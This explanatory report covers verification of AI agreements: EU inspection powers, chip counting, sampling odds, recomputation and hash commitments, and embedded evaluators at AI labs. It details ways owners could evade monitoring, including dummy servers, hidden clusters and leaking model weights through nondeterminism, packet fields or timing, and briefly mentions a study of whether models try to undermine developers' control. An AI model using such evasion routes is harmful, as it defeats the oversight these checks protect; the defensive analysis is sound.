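The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. For the most capable models, the documentation includes the amount of computation used in training.

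If this is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it may evaluate the model under Article 92 and appoint independent experts to do the work. It may demand access through an API (an interface that lets outside programs send the model questions and receive its answers) or through other technical means, "including source code". A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 100 billion euros could be fined up to 3 billion, six times the most it could pay in daily penalties under DORA.

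An API protects the weights well because the experts can test the model without receiving a copy, but they have to trust the developer to connect them to the right model. Source code would show them more about how the developer built the model, though it normally does not contain the weights. Article 92 does not mention weights, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no power to demand them. The Commission could reply that "other technical means" covers weights when more limited access would not be enough.

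The rules for models give the Commission no power to enter premises. However, national authorities that supervise products in the EU can enter business premises and make unannounced inspections, and the act as adopted gives the Commission the same powers over an AI product whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Commission might therefore be able to enter a company's offices when investigating its chatbot.

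Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion gives developers more protection than secrecy alone, because data the authorities no longer hold cannot be stolen from them. The act also excludes AI systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes, so the Commission does not need a way to inspect those systems without exposing them.

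The table compares what each inspector may see. It leaves out the outside evaluators that AI companies pledged in September 2026 to admit, because their access will depend on the companies' consent.

| Inspector | Building | Records | Chips | Code and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial overseer | May enter and seal rooms | May examine and copy them | May examine those that serve financial firms | Only as part of a service to financial firms |
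| Bank's auditor | May enter under the contract | May copy relevant ones | Depends on the audit's scope | Depends on the audit's scope |
| American export official | May visit if the buyer and often its government cooperate | May ask for them | May check that they are present | No general right |
| European Commission, under the rules for models | No right to enter | May demand documentation | No right to examine them | May demand access to the model and its source code |

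### Why these inspections are easier than those between rivals

An inspector and a cloud company in the EU are subject to the same courts, so a judge can settle a dispute over whether a record is relevant, and the company has to obey the ruling. Test ban inspectors at a missile depot cannot appeal to anyone with power over the host country.

The company also benefits from cooperating because it keeps its European customers or receives its chips, whereas an army that opens a depot to inspectors mostly gains relief from suspicion. Financial supervisors look mainly for poor security and weak emergency plans, which a company has less reason to hide than a state has to hide a nuclear test. Even a long record of smooth inspections under DORA would therefore provide little evidence of how well the same methods would catch deliberate cheating.

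It also matters whom the inspector works for. A bank supervisor who learns how a data center protects its network doesn't work for a military that could use the knowledge, and if a trade secret leaks, a court can at least award damages. Damages would be a poor remedy for stolen model weights, because the thief would still have the model. An American official in a Chinese data center works for a military rival, so end-use checks resemble arms inspections more than the European inspections do. End-use checks also depend on the sale of American chips. If China made enough good chips of its own, the United States could no longer gain access by threatening to cut off supplies.

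## Counting chips in an AI data center without exposing its secrets

American officials can visit a foreign data center to look for exported chips because the buyer wants more of them. No agreement between the United States and China to limit AI chips exists yet, and such an agreement could not rely on that incentive. If it capped the number of AI chips in each country, or the size of a cluster (a group of chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one task), inspectors would have to count chips in buildings full of valuable secrets.

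Counting AI chips is in one respect easier than counting warheads, because most AI chips are commercial products whose shape is not secret. The owner's secrets are mainly how it arranges the chips and what it uses them for. An inspector can look at a chip without learning anything about the model in its memory.

### What inspectors need and what owners protect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, separates information about who owns chips from information about how the chips are used. A full declaration of use would contain model weights and algorithms, an AI company's most valuable property, while a declaration of ownership would cover only buildings and hardware. An adversary could use the ownership declaration to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each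 other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

Counting chips requires only information about ownership. The table pairs each fact an inspector needs with an observation that should reveal little else.

| What the inspector must learn | What the owner may want to hide | Least revealing observation | How a cheat might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Design of the racks and their cooling | A count of all racks, and a look inside a random sample | Dummy servers with copied labels |
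| Type of chip | Designs of custom chips | Serial numbers, and a coded reply from a few working chips | Moving labels, or extracting a chip's secret key |
| Size of each cluster | Layout of the network | Number and capacity of the cables leaving each group of racks | Adding cables after the visit |
| Hidden rooms | Military work, security arrangements | The building's dimensions, compared with its plans | Putting the chips in another building |
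| Undeclared chips in use | Customers, and how busy they are | Total power used over a day | Mixing AI chips with ordinary computers |

A second-by-second record of power use could show when a customer started a large job and how long it ran. A daily total hides most of that but still puts an upper limit on how many chips could have been running at full power. Similarly, inspectors can examine the cables between two groups of racks to find out whether the groups could work as one cluster, without seeing how the owner has connected the chips inside each group.

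Of these observations, only the coded reply requires a connection to the owner's computers. Model weights are therefore fairly safe from an honest inspector who only counts chips. Military work is harder to protect because the existence or size of a military hall may itself be secret.

### Racks, labels and covers

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now but hard to scale, because it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI. The scheme's designers judge its highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible." That level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception.

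*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure for a visit. Avellar and Grunewald wrote it for American export controls but suggest it could also help monitor international agreements. Before the visit, the company gives the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a map of the building or its racks, shipment records, and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the declared number and check the serial numbers of a random sample. They also photograph the equipment they check and record any discrepancies.

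A serial number is weak evidence by itself. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet, look for tampered labels, and physically test whether the equipment works.

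The most obvious way to borrow from warhead inspections would not let inspectors confirm how many chips are present. It would put a cover over each rack to hide the cooling and wiring, with a window for the serial number. START I's covers worked because a warhead takes up space, so inspectors could tell how many would fit under one. But an empty server is the same size as a full one, and the serial number is not reliable evidence because the alleged smugglers copied those labels.

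Inspectors could still count covered racks if they had other evidence that the equipment inside was real. They could measure the power going into a covered rack while it was working, which would expose an empty box but not one containing an electric heater. They could also request a digital signature. Advanced AI chips contain unique secret keys, and a chip can use its key to sign a random number that the inspectors have just chosen. The signature shows that the chip with that key is switched on and connected, without revealing anything about the rack's design. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and signatures as confirmation. The inspectors could then choose a few racks for the owner to uncover.

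### Seals, cameras and hidden rooms

A count is valid only on the day of the visit unless something shows that the chips have stayed in place. Inspectors could put a numbered tag on each rack and a seal across its door, then check for broken seals when they return.

Repairs would complicate the use of seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or more than one a day. Staff would often have to break seals to make repairs, so inspectors would need a way to tell a repair from a removal. The owner could, for example, open racks only in front of a camera and keep every broken chip until the next inspection.

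Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that after inspectors have counted the chips, cameras mainly have to show that no declared chips leave the building. Cameras pointed at the doors can do this, and they reveal much less than cameras pointed at the racks.

The owner could also tamper with a camera or feed it false pictures. The IAEA puts its surveillance cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that the second records anyone who interferes with the first. To guard against AI-generated video, they suggest encrypting the streams and adding a laser scanner that detects movement across a boundary, so that a forger would have to fool two different kinds of sensor at once.

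A cheating owner could also put chips in a room that the inspectors never enter. Baker and colleagues treat a hidden cluster inside a known data center as a separate problem from a secret data center elsewhere. To find a hidden cluster, inspectors can compare the building with its plans. If the outside wall is 120 meters long and the halls and corridors add up to 105, the owner has to explain the other 15 meters. Inspectors can also follow the power cables and cooling pipes, since a room full of chips needs both. Building plans would be useful to a burglar or a saboteur, so the owner could reasonably insist that inspectors read them only on site.

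Some checks don't require a visit. In a video walkthrough, the owner's staff carry a camera through the building while an inspector tells them where to go and which rack to open. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random returns, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send in chips, chosen by serial number, for examination. Returns protect the building's secrets because the inspectors never see inside it. But a returned chip shows only that the owner still had it within a day or two's travel, not how large a cluster it came from.

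### The draft treaty of November 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty with the fullest set of inspection rules for AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think an AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some well-known models of 2025 had used. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

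The draft measures computing power in multiples of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s counts as a covered cluster and has to be in a declared building. A single modern rack with 72 chips is well over that limit. Each country would have 120 days to bring its covered clusters into declared buildings and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and network connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction.

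Monitoring at declared sites would be continuous and could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the technical body decided it could not tell whether the chips complied with the rules, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Under the draft, countries should avoid putting AI chips in the same buildings as other computers. This would help protect military work, because if an army keeps its ordinary computers in a separate building, inspectors can examine the AI chips closely and need only confirm that the army's building has no large group of AI chips. Scher and colleagues compare this with START I, which forbade countries from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. They accept that owners often keep the two kinds of computer together today and that separating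 them might cause more trouble than it saves.

Separation does not help when the military work itself runs on AI chips. For such sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. According to the draft, armies and intelligence agencies will probably want this, but other countries may consider different rules for different sites unfair. Such rules would also create an incentive to call a site sensitive. The draft leaves it to the technical body to decide how much access a military site could refuse and what its owner would have to offer instead.

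### Visits to suspected sites

Under Article X of the draft, any member could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information about a violation. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, compared with up to 108 hours after the team's arrival under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 24 hours, officials from another member could watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. The inspected and requesting countries would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

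The weak point is the decision to inspect, which requires consensus in an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects. Scher and colleagues rely partly on other evidence to make up for the possibility of a veto. Both powers would keep gathering their own intelligence, and whistleblowers would have a right to protection and asylum. A veto would also look suspicious, though a country could claim it was protecting a military secret.

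Smaller clusters are harder to find for inspection. The authors think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100s, partly from satellite pictures of their power lines and waste heat. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their timetable allows two years to register every covered cluster, which fits poorly with the 120 days in the treaty text.

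Some suspected sites would be easy to clear without exposing much. A secret data center needs a great deal of electricity, so one proposal is to visit heavy users such as aluminum smelters to check that nobody has converted them. Rows of racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside. Even if the smelter's owner covered its control panels, put away its papers and forbade all instruments, a short walk through the building would show whether it had become a data center.

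### Who would see the results

Article X requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with the host's sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. But another paragraph of the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. If a Japanese company's network connections were in the register, both governments would get them. This rule is based on the belief that neither power would trust an international body to do its checking. Confidentiality would therefore depend almost entirely on limiting what inspectors collect.

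The register would also be a list of targets. As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware to stop somebody from building superintelligence, and its authors count it as an advantage that chips in known buildings are easier to disable. Baker and colleagues' Cold War comparison is less reassuring here, because the nuclear treaties did not authorize attacks on the bases they listed. A government that expected to comply with the treaty might accept the risk, but it would have to trust its rivals' judgment about what counted as a violation.

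### When the visitor is the threat

An inspector in a missile silo can steal only information, but a visitor to a data center with a few seconds at an unlocked server could plug in a device that copies data or lets someone in later over the network. The visitor could also damage equipment, or learn enough about the power supply to help someone else do the same.

The draft treaty forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a site where they are checking a training run. Letting the host approve individual inspectors also helps, but the host could then reject the most capable ones. The owner could also escort inspectors, search them at the door and ban telephones, as secure buildings usually do. The owner's photographer could take the pictures, as in New START.

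These precautions conflict with the advice to test whether servers are real, since the owner will not want a foreign official to touch the servers. The inspector could instead choose a server and direct the owner's technician through steps such as opening the lid, pulling out a board and holding the chip's label up to the light. That would probably expose a dummy. This method is less reliable for checks that depend on an instrument, as the hosts' tampering in FT-34 showed.

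Equipment that stays behind is riskier than a visitor who goes home. A device attached to the network could copy the traffic it is supposed to measure. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides vet such devices thoroughly and restrict what they can do. One way would be for the inspectors to bring several identical power meters. The owner would choose one at random to take apart, and the inspectors would install another. A clamp around a power cable is easier to accept than a device on a network cable, because it does not handle any of the owner's data. (A very fast power meter might still reveal something about the computations, so the owner would want to limit how often it takes a reading.)

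The draft treaty also permits equipment that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely, which isn't necessary for counting them. An owner could reasonably fear that a rival would find a way to use this equipment without permission. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any monitoring device that can also enforce the rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

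### Opening 100 racks out of 1,400

Inspectors cannot open every rack in a large data center, so they check a sample. Suppose a site has 1,400 racks of 72 chips each, or 100,800 chips in total. The agreement lets the owner run existing models on separate racks but forbids connecting the racks into a larger cluster. The owner has secretly wired 14 racks together to train a new model. An inspector who opens any of those 14 will notice the extra cables.

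The inspectors open 100 racks, chosen at random, which leaves 1,300 unopened. They miss the violation only if all 14 illegal racks are among the 1,300. The chance of that is:

(1,300 / 1,400) × (1,299 / 1,399) × … × (1,287 / 1,387) ≈ 0.35

There is one fraction for each illegal rack. The inspectors therefore have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one.

| Racks opened | Chance of finding at least one of the 14 |
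|---|---|
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 270 | 95% |

Even a 65 percent chance of being caught may deter an owner who would lose a great deal. Three visits, each with a new random sample, would raise the chance to about 96 percent, as long as the cables were still there.

The 14 racks contain 1,008 chips. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and newer chips would take less time. The owner could then unplug the cables before inspectors arrived. If inspectors came on four random days a year, the chance that any visit fell within a particular 12-day period would be only about 12 percent. Because they would check only a sample, they would catch the violation about 8 percent of the time. Seals on unused network sockets would help much more than extra visits, because a broken seal would show that a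 socket had been used even after the cable was removed.

### If the owner may close 5 percent of the racks

Now suppose the agreement lets the owner close 5 percent of its racks, or 70 racks, to protect military work. The test ban treaty lets a state close the same share of a full-size inspection area. The owner could put all 14 illegal racks among the closed ones. The inspectors' chance of finding one would then fall from 65 percent to zero, even if they opened all of the other 1,330 racks.

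Letting the owner close fewer racks helps only if the whole violation can't fit in them. If the owner could close just ten, at least four of the 14 violating racks would have to be in the open part, and a sample of 100 would find at least one of them about 26 percent of the time. Otherwise, the inspectors need evidence about the closed racks. If those racks are together in one hall, meters on the cables entering it can provide some evidence.

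An H100 uses about 700 watts, so at full power the chips in the whole building would draw about 70 megawatts and those in the 14 illegal racks about 0.7 megawatts. A meter on the building's main supply would have to detect a difference of 1 percent, which normal daily variation in power use could easily hide. The 70 closed racks would draw at most about 3.5 megawatts, and the 14 illegal racks would account for a fifth of that, so the meter should be at the edge of the closed hall.

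How much the meters reveal depends on what the owner has declared.

| Declared use of the closed hall | Actual use of the 14 racks | Power reading | Network reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All racks switched off | Training a model together | About 0.7 megawatts instead of almost none | Little traffic |
| Racks running separately | Training a model with racks outside the hall | May look normal | Heavy traffic across the boundary |
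| Racks running separately | Training a model together | May look normal | Little traffic |

In the second case, the parties could do better by limiting connection speed than by measuring the traffic. With current methods, chips need much faster connections to train a model together than to run an existing one. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on connection speed especially promising for this reason. They give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. These chips could answer users' questions but could not usefully join a larger training run. A slow cable at the edge of the closed hall would have the same effect, without anyone having to read the military's data. The inspectors would still have to make sure there was no second cable.

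The meters do not detect the third case, in which the 14 racks work together entirely inside the hall. The power reading might show an unusual pattern, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can tell from power alone what chips are doing when a government is trying to disguise it. The inspectors would have to examine the computations or see some of the closed racks.

Inspecting even a few of the closed racks would make a large difference. If 14 of the 70 closed racks were illegal and the inspectors could pick ten of the 70 at random, they would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one illegal rack. That is better than they could do by opening 200 racks in a building with no closed part. The owner could have a day to move the military work to other racks, erase the memory and remove the storage drives, so that the inspectors would see only ordinary hardware.

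The owner could use the same day to remove the illegal cables. To prevent that, inspectors could visit the hall before the military moved in, when it held no secrets, and seal every network socket that the declared layout did not use. Later they would only have to check the seals on the ten racks. The work would already be gone by then, so an owner that refused even this check would be protecting very little. Its refusal would be good evidence that something was wrong.

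### No field trial yet

Inspectors do not appear to have held a field trial of counting chips in a working AI data center under rules like these. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, places trial inspections in the fifth phase of a plan for an international AI agency, after governments have agreed on safety rules and begun to monitor them. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. Both the pilots and these tests could start before a treaty, because a company could let a friendly government practise in one of its buildings.

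A useful trial could follow the design of FT-34, with levels of access ranging from walking past covered racks to looking inside them. The host would hide a known number of illegal racks, some of them in a closed hall, and set out a few dummy servers with genuine labels. Security staff would list what each inspection team could have learned about the network, the customers and the building, then search the site for anything the inspectors had left behind. The organisers could have the inspectors plant a few harmless devices to find out how many the host's staff would miss.

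## Checking what the chips compute without seeing the model

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center and seal their connections, but that reveals little about what the chips compute. A cluster with the fast cables that training requires can also answer customers' questions, and it looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering questions. An owner could serve customers during an inspection and train a forbidden model afterward.

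Whether inspectors need to check what chips compute depends on how an agreement defines its limit. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, governments can limit either processing speed or the total number of operations. Inspectors can check a limit on speed by counting chips, because each type has a known top speed. The total number of operations also depends on how long the chips worked on one model, so to check that limit, inspectors need evidence about the computations.

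A full record of a training run would reveal the model, so researchers have looked for ways to check the record without reading it.

### Signed reports, fingerprints and repeated work

A chip can provide evidence of what software it is running through a process called attestation. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short string of characters that identifies it, and the chip signs the hash with its secret key. The inspectors, who can be in another country, then compare the hash with that of a program both sides have approved.

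Nvidia's recent AI chips already offer attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of features that hide code and data even from whoever operates the machine. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers these features a possible basis for a treaty. But it cautions that Nvidia did not design the version on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. An owner who extracted a chip's key could sign a false attestation.

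Hashes are also useful without special chips. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the original file, or make a second file with the same hash. An owner can therefore hand over the hash of a training record in March and show the record to a trusted checker in June. If the record's hash matches the earlier one, nobody has changed the record in between. This is called a commitment, and it serves the same purpose as the New START rule that escorts had to declare every missile's warheads before the inspectors chose one to check.

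However, a false record can still have a valid hash, so someone has to test whether the record is true. The usual proposal is to repeat a random sample of the work. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model during training, so a checker can start from one snapshot, apply the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next recorded snapshot. For a model that serves customers, the checker can repeat a question and compare the new answer with the recorded one.

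If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding misreporting that affects one record in a thousand. The number of checks does not grow with the size of the data center, which makes the method attractive for very large ones. The calculation assumes that a false record always fails when the checker repeats the work.

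Even then, recomputation shows only that the declared work took place. To find undeclared work, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, and checkers verify the entries. The owner then has to show that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain for a violation.

Inspectors can also monitor the network. Taps placed on the cables between chips could intercept the data and compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues treat this as a layer of verification separate from features inside the chips, which inspectors could add to existing equipment. Taps at the edge of the building handle much less data. They can make it hard to get a finished model out, but they cannot prevent secret training inside.

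### A data center that both sides have checked

The Oxford report combines these methods. Inspectors from both sides first examine the owner's data center and make sure all its outside communication passes through known cables. Purpose-built devices on the network then record the traffic. The owner keeps the full copy, and the inspecting party receives only a stream of hashes.

The checks run in a second data center, preferably in a neutral country. Both sides inspect its hardware, watch it continuously and control who enters. When the inspecting party questions a piece of work, the owner sends the full encrypted record there. The computers confirm that the record matches the earlier hash, run the inspecting party's tests on it, and release the agreed result to both sides. They then delete the record.

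The inspecting party may keep some of its tests secret too, because an owner who knew them could prepare a model to pass. Confidential computing is supposed to let one machine run the secret tests on the secret model without either side seeing the other's data.

In a second version of the scheme, the owner's chips produce the commitments through attestation, without new network devices. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could use both versions at once. A cheating owner would then have to defeat two kinds of hardware that rely on different secret keys.

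The neutral data center is an information barrier, since the inspectors see only the result of each test. But a warhead detector always runs the same test, whereas inspectors of AI models may want to write new ones, which they could use to spy. For example, a test could return "yes" if the model uses a certain training technique. That information would be irrelevant to the treaty but might be very valuable to a rival. The owner therefore has to examine the test code before it runs. If part of that code is secret, other software has to check it on the owner's behalf.

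Some questions may be too difficult for automatic tests. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could then examine the material inside the neutral data center and send out one yes-or-no answer per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, the report considers banning them from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years, or even keeping them in isolation, though it concedes that isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

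### Why each side has to trust the device

The owner of a data center fears that a recording device on its cables will send the inspecting party more than hashes, while the inspecting party fears that the device will skip some traffic or record false data. Both fears are reasonable, because FT-34 showed how easily a host can tamper with instruments, and Harack and colleagues cite evidence that 1,000 power readings a second from a chip can reveal data it is processing, even with confidential computing switched on.

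New START dealt with this problem by letting both sides examine the radiation detectors. A modern chip is much harder to examine, because nobody can inspect its entire structure without destroying it. The Oxford report recommends using older technology to make simple devices that the two sides could examine or manufacture together.

Cankaya and colleagues instead designed a gateway that contains no processor both sides have to trust. It sits where traffic enters and leaves the data center and uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber without electronics. The owner receives a copy of everything the device sends to the inspecting party, recomputes the hashes, and confirms that the message contains nothing else. The inspecting party can use another splitter to check that the owner's equipment has not altered the hashes on the way.

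A cheating owner might still hide a message in the traffic. Internet packets contain fields that normally hold random numbers, and the owner could replace these numbers with pieces of a stolen or forbidden model. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two to produce the replacements, so neither side controls them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the owner could otherwise encode a message in the timing gaps between them.

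Nobody had built this gateway when the paper appeared in June 2026. A simulation written in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other researchers have built devices that clean up packets at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. The device would still need testing by people trying to defeat it.

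### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty of November 2025. At the chip speed used in that draft, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the limit in about 12 days, or 288,000 chip-hours. An owner has 10,000 of these chips, which inspectors have already counted, and claims that its only training run this month stayed under the limit. The figures below are invented.

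| Declared use in 30 days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training one model | 200,000 |
| Answering customers | 6,800,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 200,000 |
| Total | 7,200,000 |

The declared run used about 7 × 10²³ operations. The owner could have broken the cap by secretly adding 88,000 chip-hours to it, so inspectors can rule this out only if the unexplained time is less than that. The 200,000 idle hours alone would be enough to break the cap if the chips had secretly been used for the run.

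1. During the month, the recording devices send hashes of the work to the inspecting party. The owner keeps the full records.
2. At the end of the month, the owner commits to the declaration in the table. It sends the declaration itself only to the neutral data center.
3. Both sides contribute random numbers, which the neutral data center uses to select records for checking. The owner sends those records in encrypted form.
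4. The computers compare the records with the hashes and repeat the selected work. They also check where the training began. The run has to start from random numbers or from a model whose earlier training is on file, or the owner could split one large run into two small ones.
5. Power meters confirm that chips really were idle for at least 150,000 of the 200,000 hours. That leaves 50,000 unexplained hours.
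6. The computers add up the results and release the verdict.

To break the cap, the owner would now have to disguise at least 38,000 hours as customer service, or about 0.56 percent of the hours declared for that purpose. If each record covers the same amount of chip time, a random sample of about 535 customer service records has a 95 percent chance of including a false one. Without the power meters, the owner could break the cap with the idle hours alone, and no number of checks on customer service would help.

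| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting party | The number of chips, the hashes, and whether the checks confirmed the claim | The weights, data and code, the exact size of the run, and how much work customers provide |
| Owner | The records selected and the verdict | The inspecting party's secret tests |
| Neutral host country | That a check took place | The records and the tests |

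The inspecting party might still be able to estimate how busy the data center was if the device sent more hashes at busy times, so the owner would want the device to send them at a constant rate.

A verdict of "not confirmed" does not prove a violation, because a broken disk or a software error could have spoiled a record. The inspecting party could ask for more records or send in a human assessor. Harack and colleagues describe a way to give the owner a reason to cooperate. The data center would encrypt the finished model with one key from each side, and the inspecting party would hand over its key only after the check. The owner could not use an expensive new model until it had answered the questions, and the inspecting party would never receive a readable copy. But the inspecting party could abuse this power to delay a competitor's product.

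### When the same work gives different results

Recomputation is simplest if a program produces exactly the same numbers every time it runs, but on AI chips it often does not. The chips round numbers after each step, so the last digits can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can vary because many processors share the work. In a language model, a tiny difference can change the next word. Honest owners would therefore fail a check that required an exact match.

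Allowing for small differences lets a cheating owner hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues use tests by Rinberg and colleagues (2025) on the open model Qwen3-30B to estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. That is less than 1/200 of what an unchecked owner could send. But a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could still leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the owner controls all the answers.

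By comparison, an owner who faked chip failures and encoded data in their timing could send only about 1,000 bits a day. Sending the same model at that rate would take more than 20 million years.

Cankaya and colleagues reply that owners can remove most of the variation. Many systems for running models already give identical results if the checker uses the same type of hardware and software as the owner and groups requests the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that is supposed to do this for a large commercial model with little loss of speed. The owner would have to record all these settings, and the neutral data center would need the same kind of chips.

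That reply is fairly convincing for models that answer customers. Training is harder to repeat because thousands of chips work together for weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates checking training records as still needing research and development.

### Compromised chips, missing chips and missing years

A cheating government might tamper with a chip before the inspectors see it. Harack and colleagues recommend inspecting the hardware, monitoring it with cameras and other sensors, and sending the chips coded questions every few seconds, so that an owner has little time to modify one unnoticed. But AI chips often break, so a chip that stops responding is weak evidence of tampering. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that no civilian AI data center is believed to be secure against a determined attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. The neutral data center would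 need that level of security because it would receive both sides' secrets.

None of these methods can detect chips in an undeclared building. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train one model across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement could not safely ignore the small ones. To find unreported chips, Baker and colleagues rely on tracking by intelligence agencies, interviews with staff, and whistleblowers. These approaches need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

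Estimates of the development time depend on what they cover. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install network devices in as little as several months, and that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. New security features inside chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to design them and owners would have to replace old chips. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

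The shorter estimates seem optimistic for a complete system. Almost a year after the Oxford report, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway was still a design with a slow simulation, and it covers only traffic at the edge of the building. The neutral data center, the tests run in it and protection against physical attack would all need separate work.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A company can also let trusted people see the secret. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch models in training, follow decisions about them and speak to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what these evaluators may see or how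 they should report it.

An evaluator with this access could check a compute cap without new hardware by reading the training logs and questioning the engineers. The evaluator would also learn much more than the yes or no that a neutral data center would provide. The companies therefore wanted to control what evaluators published. People quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

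Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six evaluators have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

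OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations, on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations may receive model snapshots, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

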